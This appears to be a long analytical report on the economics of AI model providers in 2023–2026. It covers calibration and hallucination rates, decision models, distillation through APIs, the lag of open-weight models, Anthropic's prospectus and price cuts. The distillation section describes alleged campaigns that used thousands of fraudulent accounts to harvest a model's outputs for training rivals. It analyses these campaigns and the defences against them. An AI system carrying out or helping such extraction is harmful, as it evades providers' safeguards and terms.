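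The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience counts for only 5% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and accuracy on the same questions counts for 10%. Reducing a hallucination rate from 50% to 11% therefore adds about two points to the index. That is more than the one-point margin by which Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Claude Opus 5.5 in October. A developer that wants to top the ranking has a reason to reduce guessing even if its customers don't pay extra for it.

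### Adding confidence afterwards

A customer can correct some miscalibration without the provider's help. If the invoice company checks a sample of Model C's answers, it will find that answers labelled 99% are right only about 91% of the time. It can then treat C like Model B and check everything, which cuts the cost from $880 to $500. But this correction can't make C as useful as Model A, because C gives every answer the same score.

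The correction works much better if the scores are wrong but still in a useful order. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes a model that scores every faulty record 0.40 and every sound record 0.10. A customer who flags records above the usual threshold of 0.50 will catch no faults, but lowering it to 0.30 will catch them all without a false alarm. Lowering the threshold this way resembles FrugalML's method of learning a separate minimum score for each label.

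The invoice company can test the scores cheaply. If it checks 59 answers labelled 99% and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such answers are wrong. The checks cost $295, and Model A's better sorting would save that much in fewer than 100 answers. A cautious company would check its first few hundred answers anyway, so it could get the sample at no extra cost. Like FrugalML's users, it would have to repeat the test after each model update.

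When a model's confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, the customer can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Running a 50-cent job five times costs an extra $2, which is less than the $3.20 per answer that good sorting saves in the invoice example. This method works through any provider's interface because it needs only the answers. But it may miss errors when the model has learned something false, since the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

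Token probabilities take less extra computation, because the model already calculates them as it writes. The customer can get them only if the provider's interface returns them, and Anthropic's version of OpenAI's chat format does not. The probabilities are also harder to interpret in models that reason first. Such a model has often settled on an answer before writing it out, so the answer's tokens can have high probabilities even if the reasoning was doubtful.

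Outside software can combine several of these signals. Cleanlab, for example, sells a tool that scores the trustworthiness of answers from OpenAI's API. When an answer relies on a web search, the customer has to ask OpenAI to return the sources so that the tool can score it properly, so even an independent product depends on what the provider's interface returns. Cleanlab's instructions for obtaining the scores are not evidence of their accuracy.

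Rival developers can also train their models to guess less, and the model with the lowest hallucination rate has changed quickly. In April 2026 xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's ranking, at 17%. By late September Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate among the leading models. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, had a rate of 28% in June, well below GPT-5.5's 86%. Other developers have not found this restraint difficult to match, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% may reflect OpenAI's priorities more than its abilities.

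### Decision models sell the probabilities

In autumn 2026 several companies began selling "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. A payments company might submit a customer's complaint and ask which team should handle it and whether it is urgent. The best-known early example was TypeSafe's Jev. Every reply includes the probabilities, so Artificial Analysis can measure the models' calibration directly, which its Omniscience test doesn't do.

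Rivals copied the idea within weeks, and by 20 October Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI all had competing services, according to Husain and Saha. OpenAI's *Decisions* describes an API that checks conditions, selects from fixed options and scores text or images. But copying the service is easier than making the probabilities useful. Husain and Saha tested six decision models on 100 logs from an AI agent that handled apartment rentals. Only three could find at least 80% of the faulty logs while keeping at least 80% of their alerts correct.

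Customers can also misread the labels in a reply. In an example from Parikh, Jev gave a restaurant review a 51% probability of being "happy" and a 49% probability of being "thrilled". The reply included a "confidence" field with a value of 0.27. A customer who read 0.27 as the chance of being right would be badly misled.

Artificial Analysis ranks these models with a score that rewards correct answers and calibrated confidence. If a model gives an answer and states a probability *p* that it is right, the score is 50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²), where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 99.5 and a wrong one scores 9.5. A wrong answer at 60% confidence scores 32, so a model loses fewer points for an error when it reports lower confidence.

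Calibration changes the rankings. In a test on résumés, invoices and research papers, Cloudflare's Clef got every answer right on 36% of the documents, compared with 24% for Celeris-1.1 Decision. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them the same score because Celeris's confidence was more reliable. The score averages the benefit over every possible threshold, so it can understate the difference for a particular buyer. Models A, B and C from the invoice example would score 92.8, 91.6 and 91.3, although they cost the company $180, $500 and $880.

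Prices for decision models again show no clear premium for calibration. Across the whole index, Celeris costs $14 per million tasks and Clef costs $859. Prices vary partly because some providers charge for a document once, while others charge for it again with each question. These are list prices, and there are no public figures on each company's margins, how many customers it has, or how often they switch.

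A customer with a labelled sample should be able to switch fairly easily by sending it to the new provider and choosing a new threshold. Some models may need more testing than others. When Artificial Analysis reworded questions or reordered their options, Mammoth 27B kept the same answer on 99% of the questions, but Clef on only 67%. A customer who had tuned Clef's threshold with one wording could not safely reuse it with another.

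The leading decision models also have little advantage over their rivals. In November the top three scored within one point of each other. Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 led because of its calibration, although GLiDE v1.2 was slightly more accurate. General-purpose language models did better than these models. Claude Haiku 5.5 got every answer right on 92% of the documents, compared with 63% for Drex Max.

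For the invoice company, that difference in accuracy would matter more than calibration. Haiku costs an average of about 0.6 cents more per task across the index. Even if the company could use Drex Max's confidence to find every document the model got wrong, it would need to check 29 more documents in every 100 than with Haiku. At $5 a check, that adds $1.45 per document, over 200 times the difference in price. A customer making millions of routine decisions, where a mistake costs a few cents, would have more reason to choose Drex Max.

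## DeepSeek and distillation: copying a model through its API

A company that buys a model's answers can use them to train its own model. This practice, called distillation, is a possible objection to step 3 of the commodity argument, the claim that training data, calibration and quality are costly to reproduce. OpenAI and Anthropic say that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have distilled their models on a large scale.

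### How a model's answers become training data

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An API rarely returns all these probabilities, so a rival usually has to train its student on the text the teacher generates.

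The simplest method is to collect the teacher's answers to many questions and train the student to answer similarly. The rival can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, then train the student to produce more answers like the highly graded ones. The teacher can also write new exercises for the student.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. US companies have also learned from one another's models. *Distilling The Moat* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had trained Grok by distilling OpenAI's models, called this a general practice among AI companies and then answered "Partly".

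### From Alpaca to reasoning models

In March 2023, Stanford researchers imitated an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for about $600. They collected about 50,000 pairs of instructions and answers from it and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, could follow instructions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on AI risk, argued that copying models through their APIs undermined the providers' business. A base model such as LLaMA is expensive to train but learns mostly from public text. The later training that turns it into a useful assistant needs little computing but relies on expensive private examples. Companies were counting on those examples as part of their advantage, but an API gives any customer the outputs of the model trained on them. Yudkowsky concluded that a profitable AI company would need an advantage unrelated to its model's abilities, a way to hide the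 model's inputs and outputs, or successful lawsuits against imitators.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) came from the Berkeley group that had trained Koala, one of the cheap models in Sernau's memo. The group trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the resulting answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. On more objective tests, however, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data, so a rival still had to pay for a strong base model.

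Reasoning proved easier to copy, at least when the student model started from a good base model. In January 2025 DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. It trained the student on about 800,000 of R1's answers, most of which included the full reasoning. On AIME 2024, 30 hard maths problems for US school pupils, the student scored 72.6% and R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. That version scored 47%. Researchers at ByteDance later reached 50% with an improved method, still far below the distilled model.

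A Stanford-led team needed far less data. It trained a similar Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models, and the model went from solving 8 AIME problems to solving 15. The examples probably taught the model to work through a problem at length before answering, and so to make better use of the mathematics it had already learned, since a thousand examples are too few to teach it much more.

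Longer tasks are harder to learn by imitation. Taboga points out that a student trained on its teacher's successful work sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If the student has a probability ε of going off course at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*. With an ε of 1%, that is 10% over 10 steps and 63% over 100. But this problem applies mainly to copying answers. If the teacher instead grades the student's own attempts, the student gets feedback on the situations its mistakes lead to.

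### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

The first prominent accusation came a week after R1's release. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said without giving details that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and of hiding its methods, according to Taipei Times (2026).

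Later that month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had held nearly 29 million exchanges since April through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September it was accusing seven labs and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

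The last column of the table estimates the cost of the answers at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, assuming 2,000 tokens per answer. Anthropic has not published their actual length.

| Company accused | When | Exchanges alleged | Cost of answers at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | $7,500 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | $170,000 |
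| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | $650,000 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | nearly 29 million | $1.5 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | $7.6 million |

The September figure may include the exchanges reported in June. Even if the answers were ten times as long, the largest operation would have cost about $76 million, excluding the cost of input.

Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own service, but it has to infer which company was behind them. It cites network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It also says the timing of MiniMax's requests matched that company's public product plans. Outsiders have not been able to check the underlying records. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the accused companies and uses the allegations to argue for limits on chip exports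 to China.

How the companies used the answers is harder to establish. Taboga notes that Moonshot's requests concerned reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas in which Kimi K3 later had its best reported results. But customers spend heavily on those abilities, so Moonshot had good reason to work on them anyway. The company has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3, and Taboga describes the claims as "contested and unadjudicated".

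Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is widely used, but that doesn't address whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

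### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

During Nature's peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). R1 may still have copied them indirectly, because its base model learned from web pages, some of which contained answers that OpenAI's models had written.

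The paper also describes a method that doesn't require another company's model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks each final answer. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely, because they score 0.25 below it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought that R1 might have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

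The published method makes it plausible that DeepSeek developed R1's reasoning independently. Outsiders can't confirm this, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* criticises the R1 paper for describing that data in a single sentence of its main text.

R1's low cost is not good evidence of distillation either, because a company can also report a low figure by using its chips more efficiently or counting fewer of its expenses. DeepSeek put the computing cost at about $294,000 for R1's reinforcement learning and $5.6 million for the base model. The second figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and later analyses questioned DeepSeek's cost claims.

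### Contracts and hidden reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to develop competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China. These rules bind only the customers who accept them, so a rival that trains on conversations other people have posted online may not have broken any contract. DSHR's Blog argues that copyright doesn't cover models, which leaves trade secret law and contract terms as the main protection. Suing would also be awkward for AI companies, since they trained their own models on other people's work and defend that as fair use.

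Technical defences can slow copying. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns in its traffic, shares what it finds with other companies and checks some types of account more carefully. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

Providers can also withhold the model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. R1 displayed its reasoning in full. Hiding this reasoning deprives rivals of some of the best training material, but it also means customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read and have less evidence for deciding whether to trust an answer.

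### Which training data stays scarce

Public text gives the leaders little protection, because anyone can collect most of it. Licensed text costs more, but sellers often license the same material to several buyers, as Reddit did with Google and OpenAI in 2024. A licence can therefore keep out a poorly funded newcomer without giving any of the large companies an advantage over the others.

Expert-written tasks are expensive for every lab. A lab might pay a lawyer to write a difficult contract question and instructions for grading the answer. At $100 an hour and five hours per task, 10,000 tasks would cost $5 million. The suppliers that recruit these experts, such as Mercor and Surge AI, work for several labs, so competitors can order similar material.

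Practice environments are copies of websites, programs or office systems in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. The API doesn't expose these environments, so a rival can't copy them directly. But the rival can collect examples of what the trained model does, or build its own environments.

*Why You’re Wrong About AI Data*, published by From the New World, argues that specialised data doesn't give a lasting advantage. The data that made ChatGPT a friendly assistant was valuable, yet every major lab soon offered a similar assistant. The article also quotes the venture capitalist Martin Casado, who says the next piece of data is worth less to the leader than to a challenger. ChatGPT's history shows that rivals can copy the results of old data, but a company with a steady supply of new data could still stay one release ahead.

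Usage records are the best candidate for such a supply. The owner of a coding tool can see which suggestions programmers kept, which they rewrote and where the model got stuck, but rivals can't. Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Developers of open-weight models collect less feedback per user because they don't see conversations on other companies' servers.

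How much this feedback improves a model is uncertain, and extra feedback may become less useful over time, as extra map data does. If the feedback leads to better answers, rivals can distil those answers too.

### How long a lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures closed models' lead over open-weight models in days. For each open-weight model, it counts back from the date the weights became public to the first closed model that had scored at least as high on an Artificial Analysis index. The lead has no clear trend.

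| Open-weight model | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Moonshot had already begun selling access to customers on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

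Epoch AI, a research group, used its own index and found a similar average lag of four months for early 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch's October figures, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

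Public tests may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions are private. Distillation could cause this difference if distilled models learn to answer familiar questions better than new ones. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distilled models could appear comparable on selected benchmarks, ASIS International reports. But developers who tune their models for public tests, or accidentally train on the questions, would produce the same pattern without distillation.

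The differences are also larger on long tasks. In preliminary tests by the UK and US governments' AI institutes, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Taboga's argument about imitation would explain this gap, though Moonshot may simply have done less cybersecurity training.

A provider's lead over other closed models can be much shorter. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index in October 2026, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied just behind them. For a customer willing to use any of these companies, neither leader had a measurable advantage over the other.

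### What a three-month lead is worth

In the pricing rule, a provider can charge an extra Δ per task for as long as its model is better than the alternatives. If it handles *N* tasks a month and the lead lasts *L* months, the lead earns it

Δ × *N* × *L*

The $3 gap per task from the first section, multiplied by 100 million tasks a month and a three-month lead, comes to $900 million. That gap assumes each mistake costs the customer $50. At $5 a mistake, it falls to 30 cents. The table shows how much the result changes with the gap and the length of the lead.

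| Quality gap per task | Three months | Six and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| $3, constant | $900 million | $1.95 billion |
| $3, shrinking steadily to zero | $450 million | $975 million |
| $0.30, constant | $90 million | $195 million |

This money has to cover the cost of training. Taboga cites estimates that computing alone cost $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A lead worth $900 million would easily cover any of these, but a 30-cent gap for three months would barely pay for GPT-4. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the estimates leave out much of the research before the final training run. A current frontier model could cost far more.

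Distillation matters because it could shorten a provider's lead over its rivals. If it cut that lead from six months to three, the provider in the example would lose $900 million. Under the earlier assumptions, a rival could buy all the answers in the largest alleged operation for about $7.6 million. DSHR's Blog blames low, subsidised prices for making distillation affordable, but the provider would have to charge about 120 times as much before those answers cost $900 million, and ordinary customers would leave long before prices rose that far.

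When the lead ends, customers still face a switching cost. At 50 cents per task, that is worth up to $50 million a month to the provider while existing customers stay. To earn more, the provider has to pay to train another model that regains the lead. Lambert thinks the best closed labs have managed this so far. He writes in Interconnects that their models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open-weight developers trying to catch up.

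Anthropic's response to Kimi K3 fits that account. Within days of K3's launch in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it. Some commentators suspect that US labs hold back finished models to release when a rival launches one, though no public evidence confirms this.

### How customers and investors reacted

Rivals won customers without reducing the leaders' total business. The share of OpenRouter's tokens that went to closed models from the four largest US developers fell sharply in 2026, but use of those models was nearly 40 times as high in July 2026 as when R1 appeared. Rivals had more effect on prices. Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3 three months earlier and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 58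 for Opus.

Taboga also compared how financial markets moved after the releases of R1 and K3. The table shows price changes from 24 to 27 January 2025 and from 15 to 17 July 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures contracts traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, because neither company had listed its shares.

| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
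| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI futures | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | – | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu, developer of GLM | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies' shares fell the most. R1's API cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors took R1's low reported costs as a sign that AI companies would need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell furthest. That fear proved wrong, or at least premature, as Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

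K3 brought no comparable fall in cost. Taboga interprets the July losses as a reaction to the arrival of another credible supplier at existing prices, which hurt companies that mainly sold models the most. Zhipu had the best open-weight model until K3 arrived. Alibaba also develops open-weight models, but it has a store, a cloud business and many other sources of income, and its shares hardly moved. This supports Azoulay and colleagues' view that complementary assets protect a company when rivals catch up with its technology.

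The evidence is only suggestive, because other news affected prices on the same days. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip companies while the conflict between the United States and Iran escalated. Taboga did not try to separate these effects from those of the releases.

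## OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 to 2026: market share, prices and margins

OpenAI's rivals copied its chat format, but Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses, built its main service on a slightly different one. Anthropic's accounts became public in autumn 2026, when it prepared to list its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for investors, is dated 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 2 November with third-quarter results. With these filings, outsiders can compare a leading model provider's prices with its costs, which they can't do with OpenRouter's records.

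### A change of leader

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveys companies about how they divide their spending on language models. It estimates that OpenAI lost almost half its share in two years.

| Share of business spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 34% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 24% | 40% |

Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it gains if other investors believe these figures. They can be roughly checked against the two companies' revenues. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, and about 85% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If the resulting $3.9 billion was 40% of business spending, OpenAI's 27% was about $2.6 billion, or a fifth of its revenue. That is plausible, because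 OpenAI earns more from ChatGPT than from its API. Menlo's market-share figures are therefore consistent with the accounts, but they could still be wrong by several points.

Payment records are another possible check. Ramp, which issues payment cards to companies, publishes figures on how many of its customers pay each AI provider. The figures don't depend on anyone's memory, but they count customers instead of dollars. A company that pays OpenAI $20 a month and Anthropic $200,000 counts once for each, so OpenAI could have as many paying customers as Anthropic and still earn much less from them.

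Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The $17.0 billion from the third quarter alone was more than OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025.

### Did business customers move?

In mid-2025 Menlo reported that 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider, and 23% had done neither. OpenAI's share was falling quickly at the same time, even though these figures seem to show that customers are hard to win from a competitor.

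Growth in spending can change providers' market shares even if no buyer moves existing work. Suppose business spending doubles in a year and all existing work stays where it is. Anthropic's share still rises from 24% to 40% if it wins 56% of the new spending, and OpenAI's falls from 34% to 27% if it wins 20%. New work has no switching cost, so a provider's share of it is better evidence of what buyers prefer than its share of total spending.

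The question about changing provider also misses customers who use both companies. According to research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*, businesses often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. A company that kept its old OpenAI programs but gave all its new work to Claude would help to change the market shares without having changed provider.

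A customer whose provider releases a better model can often adopt it by changing one line of code. Most would do that before considering a rival, even if switching were easy, so the 66% figure does not prove that switching is hard either.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that the previous year's customers were together spending nine times as much. Twilio's equivalent, net expansion, was 161% in the year it listed. Many of Anthropic's customers could still have left. If half had gone, the rest would have needed to spend 18 times as much as before, which is possible for companies that had only been experimenting with AI in 2025. The rate also excludes what these customers spent at OpenAI.

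Customers moved quickly from one Claude model to the next. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes that new models drive the company's growth. Kedrosky sees the same figure as a sign of weakness, because Anthropic has to keep replacing its products to keep its sales. Both are right, and their readings match the pattern on OpenRouter, where new models mainly displaced older ones from the same family.

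### Better code or a better coding tool?

Programming accounts for much of Anthropic's lead. InterCapital puts Claude at 42% to 54% of business use of AI for coding, compared with about 21% for OpenAI. InterCapital doesn't name the survey behind these figures, but they match Menlo's, so they probably don't confirm Menlo's independently.

Buyers may have chosen Claude because it wrote better code, or because they liked Claude Code. A programmer gives Claude Code a task, such as fixing a bug, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and presents the changes for review. Claude Code is an interface in the wider sense, so it should keep customers better than a request format does.

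Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code the biggest cause of the company's growth. Claude Code's annualised revenue was more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. But Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was $4.7 billion, or $18.9 billion annualised, so Claude Code accounted for roughly 13%. Even if the true share was twice that, most of the revenue came from other sources.

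The timing also suggests that Claude was winning customers on model quality before Anthropic had a successful coding tool of its own. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, after its share in Menlo's survey had doubled from 12% to 24%. Programmers on OpenRouter preferred Claude in early 2025, even though they were using it through other companies' coding apps.

Claude Code was also easy to imitate. OpenAI released a similar program, Codex CLI, two months after Claude Code and a cloud version the following month. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that programmers who use independent tools such as OpenCode or Zed can try another company's model by changing a setting. The work of adopting a tool, such as training staff, approving its security and negotiating a contract, is more likely to keep a large company from switching. About 21% of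 Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from subscriptions, which include access to Claude Code, and the rest came from customers who pay for what they use.

Selling finished products can also drive away API customers. Spellbook, which makes contract review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Anthropic had become a competitor, which was reason enough for Spellbook to move its spending even if OpenAI's model was no better or cheaper.

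### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. The increase also shrank in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so a larger base only partly explains the slowdown. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the cause of the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

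Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's models had lost ground in practice. He writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that usage is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

If the models caused Anthropic's growth to slow that summer, that would be evidence against Claude Code as a strong source of advantage, because customers still had the tool, their subscriptions and their habits. The dates only partly support this explanation. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so it could have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter. Complaints about the Opus models fit the timing better, since Opus 5 arrived in late July.

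Lower prices slightly slowed Anthropic's revenue growth. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had bought the same amount at the higher prices.

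During the quarter, however, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice and at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. A company with falling demand would have little reason to do that, unless it needed the extra capacity to train models.

Anthropic's growth had not returned to its spring pace by the end of October. InterCapital puts annualised revenue at $47 billion in late May, and Sacra estimates $65 billion in July and $80 billion at the end of October. Opus 5.5, which users liked much better, was then only five weeks old. The third quarter is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic won less new work when its models were less popular, but poor evidence that existing customers left, because revenue still rose by almost half in three months.

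### Four months of price cuts

OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices repeatedly between June and October 2026. The table uses Woolf's list and shows input, output and cached input prices, in that order, in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Previous price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 / 6.00 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 5 / 30 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.40 |
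| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1, replacing Fable 5 | 10 / 50 / 1.00 | 10 / 50 / 0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 / 20 / 0.40 | 2 / 10 / 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna, replacing GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 / 0.02 | 0.10 / 0.50 / 0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5, replacing Opus 5 | 5 / 25 / 0.50 | 4 / 20 / 0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, replacing GPT-6 Sol | 2 / 10 / 0.20 | 2 / 10 / 0.10 |

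Anthropic also launched Claude Sonnet 5 at the end of June at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output, which it made permanent in August. In October, Google also made a launch offer on Gemini 4 Carbon.

The cuts to cached input matter most for coding agents, which send the whole history of a task again with every call. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 50 calls. Each call adds 2,000 tokens of new input, such as the contents of a file, and the model writes 600 tokens in reply. New input comes to 100,000 tokens and output to 30,000. The history grows by 2,600 tokens per call, so over the whole task the agent resends

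2,600 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 3,185,000 tokens

If all the history comes from the cache, the task costs $2.84 on Claude Opus 5, made up of $0.50 for new input, $0.75 for output and $1.59 for cached text. On Opus 5.5 it costs $1.64, made up of $0.40, $0.60 and $0.64 respectively. The next table shows the cost of the same task on other models, excluding any fee for storing the cached text and assuming each model uses the same number of tokens.

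| Models | Cost before | Cost after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.99 | $0.82 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $2.84 | $1.64 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | $5.69 | $3.30 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna | $0.60 | $0.06 | 91% |

Woolf estimates that Fable's cheaper cached text lowers the cost of using it by 70% to 75%, because cached text makes up 96% to 99% of the text a coding agent uses. The 96% to 99% figure seems to be a share of tokens rather than of spending. In this example, cached text is 96% of the tokens but only 56% of Fable 5's bill, since a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. Even in a task of 200 calls, where cached text reaches 99% of the tokens, the saving would be 63%.

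The example also shows how agents can increase revenue without tying customers to a provider. Fixing the bug takes 3.3 million tokens, about 50 times as many as the job in the first section, so a company that gives its programmers an agent can quickly become a much larger customer.

Indexes of what customers pay also fell. Ramp reported a 41% fall in its customers' effective token price. Vercel, which routes requests to many models, reported in its October index that its average cost per token was 56.7% below the April level, according to Woolf. Total spending through Vercel still rose. An effective price is total spending divided by total tokens, so it falls when customers choose cheaper models or reuse more cached text, even if list prices stay the same. Such changes could explain some of the difference between the two indexes.

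### Rivalry or cheaper computing?

The timing of the cuts suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to each other. Both announced new models at lower prices on the same day in September. A week later, OpenAI halved the price of cached text on its Sol model to 5% of the input price, the same percentage that Anthropic charges on Opus 5.5.

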